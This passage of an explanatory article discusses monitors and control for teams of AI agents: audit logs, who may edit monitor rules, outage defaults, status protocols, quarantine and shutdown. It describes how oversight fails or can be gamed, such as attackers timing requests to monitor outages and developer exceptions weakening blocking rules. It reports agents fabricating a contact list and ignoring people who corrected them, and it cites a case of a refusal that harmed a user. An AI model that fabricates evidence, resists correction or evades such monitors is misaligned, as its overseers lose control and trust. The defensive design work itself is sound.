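An auditor can rerun a policy engine's decision from its saved rules and state. Rerunning a monitor gives a new verdict that may differ from the original, so the log has to preserve what happened at the time. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, handoffs, intermediate outputs and relevant context, with a separate identity for every running copy of an agent. For the €8,000 draft to supplier 4711, a useful record would contain:

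- the exact call, the agent that made it and the principal it acted for;
- the version of the written rules, the batch total and the user's limits;
- the monitor's model version, settings and complete instructions;
- the exact input, including the form made from the supplier's email;
- the verdict and stated reason, or a note that no verdict arrived;
- each voter's answer, if there was a vote;
- what the enforcement point did and who overruled it, if anyone.

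Logs should record missing verdicts separately. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action but doesn't add it to the list of recent denials. A company that counted only the actions on that list would underestimate how often its monitor fails.

Even this record doesn't show why the model reached that verdict from that input. Staff can change one fact and run the monitor again, but they would need many runs to separate the effect of that change from ordinary variation. Some harm also has no single decisive step, because many individually reasonable actions combine to cause it. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. In these cases, staff can trace the harm only to the group, even with a complete log.

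A vote can have the same effect on responsibility. If a payment needs two approvals out of three and all three voters approve a fraudulent one, the person responsible for each voter could truthfully say that changing that one vote would have made no difference. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability to roles in advance, such as a system owner or an approval authority. The payments team could make one named manager answerable for the voting rule and its results, regardless of how each voter votes.

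### What the monitor holds and who can change it

The permission table blocks the invoice agent from the supplier mailbox and the mail agent from the purchase orders. A monitor that connects these sources must receive material from both, so it holds more information than any agent it watches. This strains the principle of least privilege, since anyone who gains access to the monitor's inputs or logs can read everything collected there.

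The monitor can also leak information by accident. Developers train most language models to talk to one user at a time, and a model that serves several has no reliable way to track who may learn what. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tasks despite explicit privacy instructions. In a payments team, the monitor is most likely to leak information when it explains a refusal. If it tells the payment agent that a supplier has written about money problems, the payment agent learns something from a mailbox it can't open. A fixed list of reason codes prevents most of this, although a code such as "possible return" still reveals a little.

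Giving the monitor a fresh context for each task limits what it can mix up. Reid and colleagues also describe replacing sensitive values with placeholders. The monitor could read "account A", while ordinary code compares the real account numbers. Detailed decision records weaken this protection because they keep the data that a privacy rule would discard. The company can store them where neither the agents nor the monitor can read them, restrict who may open them and set a deletion date.

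Whoever edits the monitor's instructions can change all its decisions without changing any permissions. Auto mode's classifier ignores auto-mode rules stored in a project's own folder, because downloaded code could otherwise include its own exceptions. Administrators can set rules that developers can't remove, but developers can add exceptions that can override some of the company's blocking rules, so Anthropic calls the combination "not a hard policy boundary". In Codex, a company's review policy takes precedence over a user's own, according to OpenAI.

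The payments team should not let any agent edit the monitor's instructions and should require a second person to approve changes. A solver can prove that an edit to written permissions allows nothing new, but there is no comparable proof for prose instructions, so the second person needs test results as well as the new text.

Someone other than the author of the instructions should also review the monitor's verdicts. That reviewer has to sample approvals as well as refusals, because suppliers complain about missing payments but rarely about excessive ones. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known-bad cases among those that human overseers review and measuring how many they catch. The same test works for the monitor if the enforcement point blocks the planted payments even when the monitor approves them. Using a second model as the reviewer helps less than it seems to, because it may make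 some of the same errors as the monitor.

### When the monitor is down

Neither laboratory presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems like Auto-review to provide deterministic guarantees. They describe a trade-off in which the reviewer is less predictable than traditional security software but more flexible in its judgment.

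A monitor can also fail to answer at all, and the designer has to decide beforehand what happens then. Let d be the share of dangerous requests among those that need the monitor, H the average harm if one goes through and D the cost of delaying a harmless one. Refusing everything costs (1 − d)D per request and allowing everything costs dH, so refusing is cheaper if

H / D > (1 − d) / d

If 10 of every 1,000 such requests are dangerous, refusing them all is cheaper on average only when the harm exceeds 99 times the cost of a delay. A wrong payment of €8,000 meets this condition if a day's delay costs €20, since the ratio is 400. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the threshold would be 999 and allowing everything would be cheaper. The calculation assumes that outages happen at random. An attacker who can cause an outage can also choose what to submit during it, so the share of dangerous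 requests may then be much higher, and refusal is the safer default for irreversible actions.

There are also arrangements between these extremes:

| While the monitor is down | Effect on the payments team |
|---|---|
| Refuse everything | even routine drafts stop |
| Refuse only requests that need the monitor | routine drafts continue, doubtful ones wait |
| Send those requests to the user | doubtful drafts continue at the user's pace |
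| Allow those requests | doubtful drafts join the batch, subject to the fixed limits and the user's release |

When the monitor fails, it's enough in most payment runs to refuse only the requests that need it and have the user handle anything urgent. Claude Code starts new sessions with manual approval if auto mode is unavailable or Anthropic has temporarily switched it off on its servers. Work can continue, but the user may suddenly face far more requests than anyone can review carefully. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed it.

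An outage also has to be visible, because the main danger of a monitor that only listens is that it can crash without anyone noticing. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format in which agents, including monitors, report their state to a central server. Each agent declares how often it will send a signal, and the server marks it unreachable if none arrives for 2.5 intervals. A monitor due to signal every ten seconds would be marked after 25 seconds of silence. An optional counter rises with every completed step and exposes a program that still runs but has stopped making progress. When a monitor disappears, the paper suggests reducing the permissions of the agents it watched until it returns.

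### When a correct refusal does harm

Bhatia and Neuman argue that a refusal can be right and still fail the user. In their invented example, a user asks an assistant agent to secure a rental apartment. The agent is allowed to pay a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application isn't completed, and to send the documents that the application requires. It pays the deposit and hands the paperwork to the letting agency's agent, which then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A monitor correctly detects the overreach and ends the process. The user loses the deposit, has no apartment and receives a generic error message.

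A person handling the application could have negotiated, complained to the agency or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman accept that the demand was improper, but object that the monitor chose between losing the apartment and losing privacy without asking the person who would bear the loss. A test that counts only right and wrong refusals would record this case as a success.

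Bhatia and Neuman also object to calling a user's intent "verified", because it can only be estimated. Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google, ties an agent's purchases to signed limits on amount, merchant and time. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, but no signature can establish that a purchase fulfils them. Bhatia and Neuman would report whether an action passes the rules and, separately, estimate how well it matches the user's intent, stating the uncertainty. The harder an action is to reverse, the higher the estimate would have to be to allow it.

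They concede that nobody can properly calibrate such a threshold, because users' acceptance of a result shows only that they tolerate it, not that they meant it. This may be too pessimistic for routine work, since the people who labelled Jing and colleagues' test cases agreed on nearly all of them. A company can compare its monitor's estimates with such labels, though the labels don't show what a particular user meant.

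#### Trust scores between companies

The estimate becomes less useful when it is sent to another company. Suppose a supplier's agent sends an invoice with a score of 0.93 for how well it matches what the buyer wanted. The conversation and evidence behind the score stay with the supplier. The buyer's payments team can accept the number unchecked, try to redo the judgment without the evidence, or ask for the supplier's internal records, which may be confidential.

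Bhatia and Neuman consider a bare score worse than none if the recipient trusts it, because a missing score would at least prompt a fresh check. They would send either a summary of the evidence or no score. They don't know whether a summary can be informative enough without revealing too much, and they conjecture that trust can't be transferred without the underlying data. For supplier payments, the policy engine can ignore outside scores. Fixed limits are easier to pass between services, because the service that receives a token can check its restrictions itself.

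#### Attaching a recovery step to the permission

Database designers have long used a method called sagas, which pairs each step of a process with an action that compensates for it if a later step fails. Some agent systems already store these compensating actions in their plan for a task. But another company's agent receives only a token, not the plan, so Bhatia and Neuman propose putting the compensating action in the token.

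Drafting a payment is a favourable test, because software can undo it completely. A token for a helper agent might say:

```
permission: draft one payment to supplier 4711, at most €4,000
recovery:   cancel the draft created with this token
```

If the task stops halfway, the helper can remove its draft without any broader access. But removing a draft also requires permission, and if that permission covered other drafts, a compromised helper could cancel payments to every supplier. The permission must also outlast the one whose effects it undoes. Macaroons are safest with lifetimes of a few seconds, but the helper may need to cancel a draft a day later. A second, longer-lived token that can only cancel this draft would solve the problem, but it would be another credential to protect. Bhatia and Neuman also point out that services can check such tokens offline, which makes it hard to notify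 every agent in a chain that the task has stopped.

The recovery step can't recover the rental deposit, because no token can make the agency return the money. Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge this and propose that the user decide instead. Before ending the process, the system would show the user what the agents have completed, what they have undone, what is pending and what nobody can reverse. Audit logs help investigators months later, but they are little help to someone with ten minutes to decide. Bhatia and Neuman don't resolve what happens if the user is asleep, when even a good summary may arrive too late.

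A simpler change would prevent some of these losses. The assistant could get the full list of required documents before paying the deposit, and the monitor could check it then. The agency might still change its requirements later, but checking the list before the first irreversible step leaves the user more choices.

Bhatia and Neuman also warn that easy recovery could make developers careless about checking intent, since the system would quietly undo their mistakes. They propose permanently recording every recovery against the agent that made it necessary. This is a hypothesis, and they haven't tested any of their proposals.

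### One place to see, stop and audit

Central oversight can catch problems that permission checks would miss. Reid and colleagues recount a mid-2025 experiment in which an agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. None of this required a forbidden action. A shared record of who created the file, and from what source, could have exposed the mistake.

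Stopping a group of agents also requires knowing which ones are running. When someone terminates a supervisor, the agents it started may keep running unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down to all of them, with time limits in case the signal doesn't arrive.

The AI agent addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard requires government agencies to monitor individual agents and their interactions continuously. It also recommends a "control tower", a central layer where staff can see which agents are running, what they cost and whether they comply with regulations. The tower may include audit trails and automatic responses to incidents. Neither provision calls for a model that votes on access requests, and ordinary software can provide most of the listed functions.

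Gosmar and colleagues describe how a central decision could reach every component at once. A group of n agents has up to n(n − 1)/2 links between them, or six for the payments team and 190 for 20 agents, so informing each component separately soon becomes impractical. Under their protocol, a sentinel that suspects an agent marks it "under review" and gives a short reason code. A coordinator compares the alert with other evidence, then quarantines the agent, reduces its permissions or returns it to normal. The status server immediately sends the change to the dashboard, the software that assigns tasks and every other subscriber. The suspect agent can't clear the mark, and a sentinel can't clear one that the coordinator set.

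The server keeps a history of who set each state, but the protocol forbids prompts, model outputs and user data in its messages. The payments team could therefore see the status of all its agents without making another copy of the supplier mailbox. The restriction would also prevent the server from connecting the email about returned goods with the invoice, so the server can't replace a monitor that reads content.

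The protocol is a draft for discussion, and it provides for announcing a quarantine but not for enforcing it. A quarantined payment agent could keep drafting payments until the payment system also rejects its credentials. The draft does not specify how companies issue and revoke the credentials for setting these states. Those credentials are themselves powerful. A coordinator acting on a false alarm could quarantine all four payment agents on the day of the weekly run, and only the coordinator or a human operator could release them.
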